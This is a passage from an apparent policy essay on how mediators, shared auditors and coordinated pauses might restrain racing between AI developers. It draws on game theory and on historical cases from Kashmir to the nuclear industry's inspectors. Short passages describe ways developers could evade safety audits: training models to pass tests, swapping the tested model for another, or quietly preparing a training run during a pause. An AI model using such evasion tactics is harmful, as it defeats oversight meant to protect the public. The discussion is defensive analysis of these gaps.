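The result assumes that the mediator is neutral, has no information of its own, meets each side privately and keeps what it hears secret. It also assumes that the sides are unsure who would win a fight. Other researchers found that private meetings don't help when the sides are unsure only about how much a fight would harm them. The mediator must also be able to commit to walking away. Hörner and colleagues find that it does no better than direct talks if both sides know it will keep seeking a deal whatever they say.

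That last condition would be hard to meet between AI developers. If Alder and Birch both claim to be far ahead, Crane has to be willing to quit and let them race. A mediator that took the job because it thought a race could be catastrophic would probably stay, and both companies could guess that it would.

The model also ends when both sides accept a split, but companies that agree to pause training have to keep choosing the pause, month after month. Confidential mediation can therefore help Alder and Birch find terms, but this result gives no reason to think they would stick to them.

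### When a biased mediator is easier to believe

Unlike the mediator in *Mediation and Peace*, which knows only what the two sides tell it, an auditor that has worked inside Birch has first-hand knowledge. Alder has to decide whether to believe the auditor's account. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a party may have more reason to believe a mediator that favours it than a neutral one.

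Suppose two rivals, Alder and Birch, are negotiating. Alder gets 6 from a deal on its own terms, 4 from a deal in which it makes a concession, and 1 from no deal. Birch will always accept a deal with the concession. It has a 90% chance of accepting Alder's terms if it is flexible and a 20% chance if it is firm. Alder should hold out if Birch is flexible, because holding out is then worth 5.5 on average, more than the 4 from conceding. If Birch is firm, holding out is worth only 2 on average, so Alder should concede.

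Crane has found out which kind of company Birch is. If Crane wants a deal and doesn't care who gains from it, it will always tell Alder that Birch is firm, because a concession from Alder makes the deal certain. Alder can predict this, so it learns nothing from Crane's advice. If Crane instead wants Alder to do well, it will advise a concession only when Alder really needs to make one, so Alder can believe it.

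This argument applies when the mediator has private information it cannot prove and the listener knows whose side the mediator is on. It also assumes that the mediator has little to lose by lying. An auditor that depends on its reputation might be honest without being biased, and an auditor that can show Alder the records doesn't need Alder's trust.

The same logic casts doubt on auditors who care only about restraint. Such an auditor would be tempted to tell Alder that Birch is holding back even if it isn't, since one company holding back is better than none. Alder would have more reason to believe an auditor who didn't want Alder to be cheated. But Birch needs the same assurance about Alder, so it might be better for each company to choose some of the inspectors who visit the other.

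### Handing over the decision

Better information still doesn't stop Alder from signing an agreement and then racing. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz therefore studied a mediator that does more than talk. *Mediators in position auctions* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) describes it as a reliable party that plays for anyone who authorizes it to, following rules it has announced in advance. It cannot force anyone to use it.

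Tennenholtz applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. The mediator announces that if both players delegate to it, it will cooperate for both, and if only one delegates, it will defect for that one. For Alder and Birch, cooperating means holding back and defecting means racing. With the same payoffs as before, Alder gets:

| | Birch races | Birch holds back | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder races | 1 | 5 | 1 |
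| Alder holds back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Alder delegates | 1 | 5 | 3 |

If Birch delegates, Alder gets 3 by delegating too, compared with 1 for racing and 0 for holding back on its own. Birch faces the same payoffs if Alder delegates, so neither gains by withdrawing, and both delegating is an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz use the term "mediated equilibrium" for an outcome that a mediator can sustain this way.

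Delegating also takes very little trust. Alder never does worse by delegating than by racing, and it does better if Birch delegates too, so even a 1% chance that Birch will delegate makes delegating the better choice. Both companies racing without the mediator is still an equilibrium, because a company that is certain its rival will race gains nothing by delegating. But it also loses nothing, so either company can safely sign up first.

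This works only because the companies hand the decision to the mediator. If the mediator only advises both to hold back, and Alder expects Birch to follow the advice, Alder can race and get 5 instead of 3. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (2015) distinguishes weak mediators, which suggest moves, from strong ones, which make moves for the players who opt in. A weak mediator achieves nothing in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and neither does a strong one if Alder can take back control after Birch has committed.

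With two companies, a binding contract that takes effect only if both sign would work as well as a mediator, because a lone signatory would race anyway. With more companies, such a contract still lapses if one refuses, whereas Ashlagi and colleagues define a mediator by what it will do for every possible group of companies that delegate to it. Five developers can form 31 such groups. The mediator could, for example, hold back on behalf of any four of the five if they were far enough ahead of the fifth. Each company would then prefer to be the one left out, so the rule would have to make staying out unattractive.

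Companies might also leave in groups. Tennenholtz reports that, in games where all players have the same options and payoffs, there is always a mediator that achieves the best total payoff and withstands defections by groups of up to k players if the number of players is divisible by k! (k × (k − 1) × … × 1). A mediator could therefore protect an agreement among six identical developers against defections by pairs and trios, but with five developers there would be no such guarantee even against pairs. Real developers are not identical, so these counts only hint at how much harder it is to hold large groups together.

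Ashlagi and colleagues extend the theory to players with private information, who report it to the mediator when they delegate. In one of their examples, the original game has no equilibrium that holds whatever the players' private information is. Adding the mediator creates such an equilibrium, in which the players delegate and report truthfully. An acting mediator can therefore sometimes deal with both of Fearon's obstacles at once.

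Delegating would mean giving the mediator control over something like the access codes to a developer's data centres. That control would have to cover all the computers the developer could use to train models, or the developer would have given up only part of the decision. Everyone would also have to trust the mediator to follow its own rules under great pressure.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which a dangerous test result at one developer makes all of them pause. It has five steps:

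1. Developers or outside experts test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to create biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. It does the same with similar models, restricts access to any it has already released and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
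4. The developer isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. An auditor may help or oversee the work.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Nobody has to stop until a test finds something dangerous, which distinguishes this scheme from a general moratorium. But Alaga and Schuett leave the most contentious details open, including how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and how similar another company's model must be before that company has to pause too.

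They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to start, check and end a pause:

| Version | Who tells the other developers | Who checks compliance | Who allows work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The developer, by publishing results | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Agreement | The developer | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
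| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Public pressure is the easiest option to arrange because it requires no contract or law, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. Developers could sign a contract that commits them to pause, with an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. They could also accept the duty to pause as a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pauses, because it can compel compliance and involves a democratic government in the decision. Until then, they favour the shared auditor as the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept.

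The shared auditor is also the closest of the four to Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator. Developers give it powers in advance, each sends it information privately, and its announced rules determine what happens next. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts that suggests why a third party might be more acceptable than mutual inspection. In it, 93% said developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but having developers scrutinise one another's work was among the least popular ideas.

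The formal mediator acts for its clients, but the auditor can only order a pause. The developer still controls the computers, so it could ignore the order and pay damages. This makes the auditor an arbitrator whose ruling binds its clients only as firmly as the contract does. It would be closer to the formal mediator if cloud companies agreed to cut off computing power during a pause, a measure Alaga and Schuett suggest.

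The scheme also lacks a rule for when only one company delegates. In the formal model, that company still races, so it loses nothing by delegating. But under this scheme, a developer that was the only one to sign up with the shared auditor would have to pause after a failed test while its rivals carried on. The contracts could fix this by taking effect only once named competitors had signed similar ones.

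The auditor would also have to be careful about what it told its other clients. If it told Birch that Alder's model had failed a safety test for cyberattack skills, Birch would learn how advanced Alder is, which could encourage Birch to race if the pause breaks down. Leaving out Alder's name would not help, because the auditor has only two clients and Birch would guess it immediately.

### Would developers accept a shared auditor?

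A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, so it may not want to give one auditor that much discretion. Alaga and Schuett reply that developers might agree if they trust the auditor, the tests are objective and their main competitors take part, but admit that even this may not be enough. Letting each developer choose its own auditor would make signing up easier, but it would also make it harder to agree on what counts as a failure and give developers a reason to pick a lenient auditor.

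Competitors might abuse the scheme by trying to trigger a pause, either to catch up or to keep their lead. To prevent this, Alaga and Schuett propose making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a failure would probably require several teams to keep quiet. These measures seem reasonable against outright fraud, but less so against a company that sincerely interprets an ambiguous result in its own favour.

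Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer, or have the auditor examine one version and release another. Alaga and Schuett point out that outside testers examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. They suggest using private test questions to prevent developers from training to the test. To detect a switched model, an auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions. Any update would change the fingerprint, though, so each significant update would need a new check.

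A pause might also achieve little, because some safety techniques make models more capable, and improvements that researchers discover during the pause could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power available for safety work, and capping how much that work may increase a model's capabilities. Someone would still have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which the AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find difficult.

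In 2023 they responded to the objection that China would catch up, saying that pauses would be short, that US export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had weaker incentives to build frontier language models because they feared their own government. The last reason looks weak now that Alibaba releases flagship models in the same month as its American rivals. The first is still plausible, but a pause too short for China to catch up may also be too short for much safety research.

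Alaga and Schuett consider US and EU competition law a serious obstacle to the scheme, but think communicating through an auditor might reduce the risk. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the benefits they expect, and that their argument relies on "abstract plausibility considerations".

### AI systems as mediators

Some researchers study mediators for AI agents, systems that act for people or companies. *AI Mediators* (2025) argues that a mediator should influence how people design these agents, because an agent's success often depends on how other agents are designed. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies Monderer and Tennenholtz's theory to agents that learn by trial and error. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to the mediator becomes an agent's best choice whatever the other does. Making the arrangement withstand defections by groups is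 much harder, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

An AI system could also mediate between developers. Each could privately enter the terms it would accept, and the system could report only whether the terms were compatible and then delete them. Developers would then reveal very little if talks failed, which might make them more willing to negotiate.

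But the system would have only the information the companies gave it, and it could not check whether they kept an agreement. The companies that would be negotiating also own the most capable models, so a mediator built on Claude or ChatGPT would be one rival's product. Comparing two sets of terms may not require a frontier model, and a simpler program that both sides could inspect would probably be easier to trust.

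## When have rival states accepted a mediator, and did the agreements last?

Rival states have used mediators often enough for political scientists to compare the results. Mediating between states is in one respect harder than mediating between companies, because no court or police force can make a state keep an agreement.

### What happens after a mediator steps in

Much of the research uses the International Crisis Behavior project, a data set of roughly 500 crises between states since the end of the First World War. Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied crises from 1918 to 2001, a period that includes about 430 of those in the data set. He found that mediation helps the two sides find terms they can both accept in the short run, but that their agreement tends to be less durable than one they would have reached without help. He attributes this to the artificial incentives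 to settle that mediators create. If a powerful state promises aid to both sides for signing, for example, they may sign terms that neither much likes. Later, as the mediator's influence wanes and the sides' demands change, the agreement no longer suits them.

The mediator's methods also seem to affect the outcome. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared mediators who mainly pass on information, those who propose terms, and those who use threats and rewards. Threats and rewards did the most to produce a formal agreement and end the crisis, while passing on information did the most to bring a lasting reduction in tension.

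The evidence against heavy pressure has since weakened. Ruhe and Volg (2021), in *Sticks and carrots for peace*, argued that the usual explanations for why heavy pressure destabilises peace either don't imply that it does or rest on unrealistic assumptions. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma* (2021), Beardsley accepted that lighter mediation does less for lasting peace than he had first reported.

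Results for civil wars are less consistent. According to Rohner's review *Mediation, Military and Money* (2022), an early study found only a weak link between mediation and successful agreements, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. Later studies found that mediated wars were more likely to end in an agreement. One of them also found that peace lasted longer after mediation, even though mediated agreements were less stable. The largest effect in the review is a 700% increase in the likelihood of a negotiated end when mediators make a couple of quick attempts and then switch to moderated direct talks. I would not put much weight on that number, because enemies who are willing to sit down together have often already become less hostile.

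Mediation may also be becoming less effective. Svensson (2026), in *Where have all the peace agreements gone?*, finds that mediation in conflicts within states has produced fewer ceasefires and peace agreements over time.

### Why the averages can mislead

Mediators don't choose disputes at random, and neither do the governments that let them in. In the studies that Rohner reviews, mediation is more common in intense crises, in civil wars over territory and in civil wars that draw in other countries. A made-up example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose mediation raises the chance of a settlement by ten percentage points in every dispute, but mediators mostly go to the severe ones:

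| Disputes that settle | With a mediator | Without a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that mediation does harm.

The bias can also make mediation look more effective than it is. Leaders already inclined to compromise may be more willing to accept a mediator, who then gets the credit for their attitude. Governments that want the prestige of a successful mediation prefer disputes they think they can settle. Powerful mediators can choose their cases, leaving the less promising ones to weaker mediators, who then look less effective than they are.

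Beardsley tried to correct for this in 2008 by jointly estimating which crises get a mediator and how they end. That is better than simply comparing crises with and without mediators, but it still depends on correctly modelling which crises get one. Rohner concludes that researchers have found it difficult to establish any causal effect of mediation. The short-run benefit seems fairly likely to me, since it fits the theory and appears in several studies of crises between states, but the long-run harm is less certain.

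### Waiting for a costly stalemate

Some scholars think the timing of mediation matters at least as much as the mediator. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, argued that rivals begin serious negotiations only when they see themselves in a "mutually hurting stalemate", a deadlock that hurts both and that neither can win by escalating. They must also believe that a negotiated way out is possible. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps, but is not essential. Even when both conditions are met, Zartman argued, negotiations may fail.

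The bargaining model in Rohner's review shows why higher costs of war can make agreement possible. Two states dispute something worth 100. The first thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war, while the second puts that chance at 35%. If fighting would cost each of them 10, the first will accept no less than 55 and the second will give up no more than 45, so they cannot agree. If fighting would cost each of them 20, the first will accept 45 and the second will give up as much as 55. Both would then prefer any split that gives the first state between 45 and 55 to war, even though neither has become more realistic about its chances.

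Critics say that the idea of a ripe moment is circular, because people recognise one only after negotiations have succeeded. Zartman replies that researchers can look for one independently of the outcome, in casualty figures, the cost of the war and leaders' statements that they cannot go on. Ripeness also differs from success, because a ripe moment can pass without anyone using it. But Zartman concedes that the theory cannot predict when a stalemate will start to feel unbearable.

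Zartman's examples don't fully answer the critics. The American diplomat Chester Crocker wrote that the conflict in Angola "ripened" in the second half of 1987, but he did so in a 1992 memoir, years after the settlement. Judgements made at the time are less reliable. In June 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Yugoslavia and decided that its leaders did not yet feel enough danger to negotiate seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this "a crucial misreading". Zartman also sets aside talks that a party enters only to rest and rearm, which makes it easy to dismiss a case that doesn't fit.

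Pain doesn't always make people more willing to talk. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, Iran's leaders treated American pressure as proof that they were right to resist. Zartman thinks this reaction is especially likely among people who regard their cause as sacred, which is a reason for outsiders to be careful about trying to create a stalemate.

### The Beagle Channel

In December 1978, Argentina and Chile were days from war over three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the southern tip of South America. Whoever owned the islands might also control a large area of the South Atlantic, where both governments expected to find oil.

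The two countries had already tried arbitration. In 1971 they agreed to accept a binding ruling under the authority of the British Crown, and in 1977 a court of five international judges awarded all three islands to Chile. Argentina declared the ruling void. It also let Chile know that it would treat an appeal to the International Court of Justice as a cause for war, according to Laudy's *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute*.

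Mediation was a compromise between the court that Chile wanted, because it had the stronger legal case, and the political talks that Argentina wanted, because it had the stronger army. Chile would accept a mediator that respected the law and was too powerful for Argentina to ignore. Argentina wanted one that would not treat the British ruling as settled. The Pope suited both because he had great moral authority in two overwhelmingly Catholic countries and no stake in the islands. The United States had far more conventional power but little influence, partly because it had suspended arms sales to both governments over human rights.

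When the foreign ministers met on 12 December, they agreed within minutes on the Pope as mediator. Later that day, Argentina's ruling junta stripped its president of the authority to approve the choice. According to one account that Laudy cites, the junta set an invasion for 22 December and postponed it by a day because of bad weather. On 23 December, John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré.

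Samoré spent about two weeks travelling between the capitals. On 8 January 1979 the two governments asked the Pope to mediate. They also promised to reduce the military build-up along their border and not to use force, according to Time's *By “the Vatican Kissinger”*.

The settlement took almost six more years. In January 1981 Chile accepted the Pope's first proposal, but Argentina raised serious objections. The two countries then arrested each other's officials, and Argentina closed the border. In 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that gave Chile the right to go to the International Court. Chile might have rushed to court before the treaty expired, so the Vatican set aside the question of the islands and spent nine months working solely on the treaty. Both countries eventually agreed to renew it for this dispute only.

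Argentina gave up its demand for the three islands only after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982 and returning to democracy in December 1983. It recognised Chile's sovereignty over them in the treaty of November 1984, Time reported. The Vatican had made this easier by proposing a bargain that a court deciding a narrow legal question could not have offered, in which Chile would own the islands but not control all of the surrounding waters.

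The Pope could not punish either country for breaking the treaty. The treaty held because both governments wanted it to, and Argentine voters had approved it in a referendum four days before the signing. Chile and Argentina were still at peace almost forty years later, when Muzas (2023) wrote about the case in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence*, so it is an exception to Beardsley's pattern. The Vatican's patience may be part of the reason. Laudy thinks it was one of the Vatican's main strengths, and that a government facing elections might have pushed for a quick deal and failed. But the mediation mostly kept the peace until Argentina changed its government, which the Vatican could not have planned on.

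### The nuclear test talks

The nuclear powers never appointed a mediator like the Pope. Instead, in the summer of 1958, they asked scientists whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests. The Geneva Conference of Experts brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six allied countries. The scientists were not neutral, because their governments had chosen them, but they could offer a technical answer that both sides had helped write.

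Each side had a reason to agree to the meeting. President Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whether a test ban could be verified, and he wanted an answer before negotiating one. The Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and was calling for a ban, so it would benefit if the experts removed the main American objection.

After seven weeks they recommended a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of tremors that instruments could not identify. Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year once negotiations began. After a last round of Soviet tests in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, the three nuclear powers, had all stopped testing.

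The technical agreement did not last long. The experts had based their estimate of how well the network would detect underground tests largely on a single American explosion. New American tests that October suggested that the network would miss much larger explosions than they had thought, and other research suggested that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a huge cavern. Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the findings. The two sides also argued over how many inspections to allow each year, and nobody ever built the network.

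The moratorium rested only on separate public statements, with no treaty. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and within about two months it had exploded the largest bomb in history.

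The Soviet Union prepared in secret for months before it resumed nuclear testing. Better detectors would not have prevented it from resuming, because it tested openly, in the atmosphere. The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. An AI developer could use a pause in the same way, by preparing the data, code and computers for a training run that would start the day the pause ended. Inspectors who checked only whether anyone was training would not notice the preparation.

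In April 1962, eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva disarmament talks tried to mediate by proposing an international commission of scientists that could ask to visit suspicious sites. The proposal didn't make clear whether a country had to let the scientists in, and each side read it in its own favour. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins also carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. One problem was that Khrushchev believed American officials had hinted that two or three inspections a year would be enough, while the United States was asking for at least seven.

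The countries finally avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could monitor with its own instruments. It had no court or penalties, and any party could withdraw on three months' notice. Whatever enforcement it had came from the prospect that rivals would notice a violation and resume testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain moved their testing underground, where the two superpowers carried out more tests than they had before the treaty. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

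### Kashmir

India's refusal of mediation over Kashmir dates from a disappointing experience with it. India took the dispute to the United Nations in January 1948, hoping that the Security Council would condemn Pakistan as the aggressor. The Council instead treated the two countries more or less as equal parties. A UN commission helped arrange a ceasefire from 1 January 1949 and proposed that the people of Kashmir vote on which country to join, but India and Pakistan never agreed on how to withdraw their troops before the vote. In 1950 the UN's mediator, the Australian judge Owen Dixon, suggested holding a vote only in the most contested area and dividing the rest, but India rejected the conditions he thought a fair vote would require.

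The UN could offer observers, international legitimacy and a procedure for deciding who owned Kashmir, and Pakistan wanted all three. It was weaker than India and did not hold the Kashmir Valley, so outside involvement could only improve its position. India held the Valley and regarded Kashmir as its own, so mediation would have reopened a question it considered closed.

In the Simla Agreement of 1972, signed after India defeated Pakistan in a war, the two countries promised to settle their differences through bilateral talks "or by any other peaceful means mutually agreed upon". India takes this to exclude outsiders unless it consents, and has refused mediation ever since. Pakistan emphasises that the text allows other means. When President Trump announced a ceasefire after four days of fighting in May 2025 and offered to help with Kashmir, Pakistan thanked him. India said the two armies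 had arranged the ceasefire directly, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump the following month that India would never accept mediation.

India has nevertheless accepted outside help on narrower matters. The World Bank mediated the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divided the region's rivers, and organised funding for the dams and canals Pakistan needed. The treaty survived three wars before India suspended it in April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir. The Soviet Union brokered the withdrawal of both armies after the 1965 war. In 1990, when another war seemed possible, the American official Robert Gates visited both capitals with intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested neither side would gain from fighting. India could use that information without letting outsiders discuss who should own Kashmir.

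No third party enforces the line that divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. UN observers have watched it since 1949, but they have no power to stop an army, and the two countries have fought several times since. The main restraint on each country is the other's military strength, which has included nuclear weapons since the 1990s.

### What recurs, and how companies differ

These three cases are too few and too famous to test a theory, but in them states accepted outside help when they feared something worse and the help did not threaten what they most wanted to keep. Argentina and Chile expected war. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. India has often suffered from the Kashmir conflict, but never enough to put the Valley at risk.

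This suggests that the leading AI developer will usually be the hardest to persuade. A company that expects to stay ahead has little reason to let a mediator discuss how large its lead should be. The leader changed often in 2026, which may help because no company can be confident of its position, but it also gives each one hope of winning. Racing is not yet hurting developers much, and they are attracting customers and investment, so they would have to act on a catastrophe that they only expect. Zartman points out that this is possible, since the negotiations that ended apartheid in South Africa began more from a shared fear of disaster than from current casualties.

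Agreement was also easier when the parties narrowed the question. The Vatican separated the islands from the sea, the test ban left out underground explosions, and the World Bank dealt with rivers instead of borders. Developers could agree to limit one kind of training run or one dangerous capability. But limiting only what is easiest to verify can shift the competition elsewhere. The superpowers moved their testing underground after the test ban, and developers who limited only public releases could keep competing inside their own data centres.

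Companies differ from states most clearly in how agreements can be enforced. Argentina could declare a binding ruling void, and nobody could make it comply. If Alder and Birch had signed a valid arbitration contract and Alder ignored the ruling, Birch could ask a court to enforce it. A government can also fine a company, demand its records or require a licence. Rohner similarly argues that disputes inside organisations are easier to settle because a chief executive can dismiss the people involved and because well-run organisations keep records of what they do. Rival companies have no common boss, but those in the same country are subject to the same government. American and Chinese developers are not, so an agreement between them would have many of the weaknesses of one between states.

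Companies are also less permanent than states. Another company can buy Birch, or Birch's best researchers can leave and found a competitor that hasn't signed the agreement. Chile and Argentina knew they would still be neighbours in forty years, which gave both a reason to protect their agreement. Competing companies that agree to limit their products may also be breaking competition law, whereas governments are free to agree to limit their weapons.

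A mediator between companies may be more likely to secure an agreement if the alternative is legal action or regulation. Chile's repeated proposals to go to court gave it some leverage against Argentina's army, even though the court never heard the case. A government prepared to regulate could put similar pressure on AI developers if they believed it would act, since they might prefer terms they had negotiated to rules imposed on them.

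## When have rival firms or scientists accepted shared safety limits?

Companies and scientists have sometimes set their own safety limits, in some cases to keep governments from stepping in. Physicists, biologists and vaccine makers have each promised to hold something back for a time, much as AI developers would under pacing. The nuclear, chemical and clothing industries set up lasting programmes to make dangerous work safer, which provide better evidence about inspection and penalties.

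### Keeping quiet about uranium

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, tried to persuade rival laboratories to stop publishing research on fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction, and someone might be able to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the story from letters and interviews.

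Only two groups were doing the crucial experiment to test whether fission releases neutrons, one at Columbia University in New York and one under Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that physicists might need to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, wrote to Paris about his own uranium work and did not mention secrecy. No cable arrived, and in March the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

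Szilard then came close to an agreement. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues, and Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that laboratories send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and so did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

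The French refused in early April. They thought a bomb was many years away and believed in open science. They also feared losing credit and funding if others published first, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Their next paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. It helped set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

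A second attempt succeeded in June 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used a committee of the US National Research Council to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He expected the journals to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Within a few weeks his committee controlled what American physicists could publish about fission. Columbia had already withheld Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

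By then Germany was defeating France, which made the danger hard to dismiss, and the request came from a recognised scientific body. Physicists also no longer had to rely on every competing laboratory to keep quiet, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through the same few journal editors.

### Pausing experiments with DNA

In 1973 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that the new bacteria might spread disease, and researchers at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risk. In July 1974 the academy's committee, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses,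 including those that cause cancer. Several of the eleven signers were leaders in the field, so they were also putting off experiments of their own.

Scientists seem to have complied with the pause, although nobody inspected laboratories and the letter set no penalty. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to replace the pause with rules that matched precautions to the risk of each experiment. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which may have made rules more attractive.

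In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the recommendations conditions of funding. The following year a group at the University of California, San Francisco admitted using a DNA carrier before the NIH had approved it, and said it had destroyed the resulting material. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared.

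Of the six cases, this case most resembles the coordinated restraint people now ask of AI developers, since competitors stopped work they wanted to do. But the pause lasted only seven months and covered a short list of experiments. Most of the researchers depended on public funding, and hardly any companies were involved. Genentech, one of the first companies to build a business on the technique, was founded only in 1976.

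### The vaccine makers' promise

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine companies developing Covid-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval until large final-stage trials had shown their vaccines were safe and effective. The companies were AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many people feared the government would rush one through. A vaccine the public did not trust would have been bad for every company.

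The companies kept their promise, but it is hard to say how much difference the pledge made. It had no inspectors or penalties of its own and didn't need them, because a company could not sell a vaccine in the United States without showing its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In October the FDA asked companies to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose. Pfizer then said it would not be ready to apply until late November, so the FDA's requirement probably did more than the pledge to prevent an application before the election.

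The pledge also did nothing about companies that had not signed. Russia had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before a large trial had tested it.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities had a strong reason to care about one another's safety, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since. Membership fell from 27 in 2007 to 22 by 2025.

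INPO inspects each plant about every two years. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), each team has 15 to 20 people, including experienced staff from other utilities. They examine areas such as maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection, watch operators handle simulator exercises, and check whether the plant has fixed the problems that earlier teams found. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, and many took what they learned back to their own plants.

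The team's report comes with a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO prepared indicators on every plant. INPO gives each new rating privately to the chief executive in charge. But Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes annual closed meetings where chief executives saw the ratings of one another's plants. Executives whose plants did badly had to face peers whose businesses those plants were putting at risk.

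A poor rating can also cost money. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer whose members are nuclear utilities, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) confirms that the results affect insurance rates. A company with poor safety can therefore pay more for insurance before it has an accident. The other utilities share the insurer's losses, so they have a financial reason to want honest inspections.

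If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. INPO had never needed to do this by 2007. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the government had closed in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, INPO wrote to the utility's directors and blamed its management. The utility's top executives soon left. According to a presentation at the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

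The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and can fine or close them, backs up INPO. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. But NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports and check that utilities had told the government about any significant safety problems INPO had found. They were not supposed to take the reports away or use them as grounds for punishment. If a company fails to report a violation, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out.

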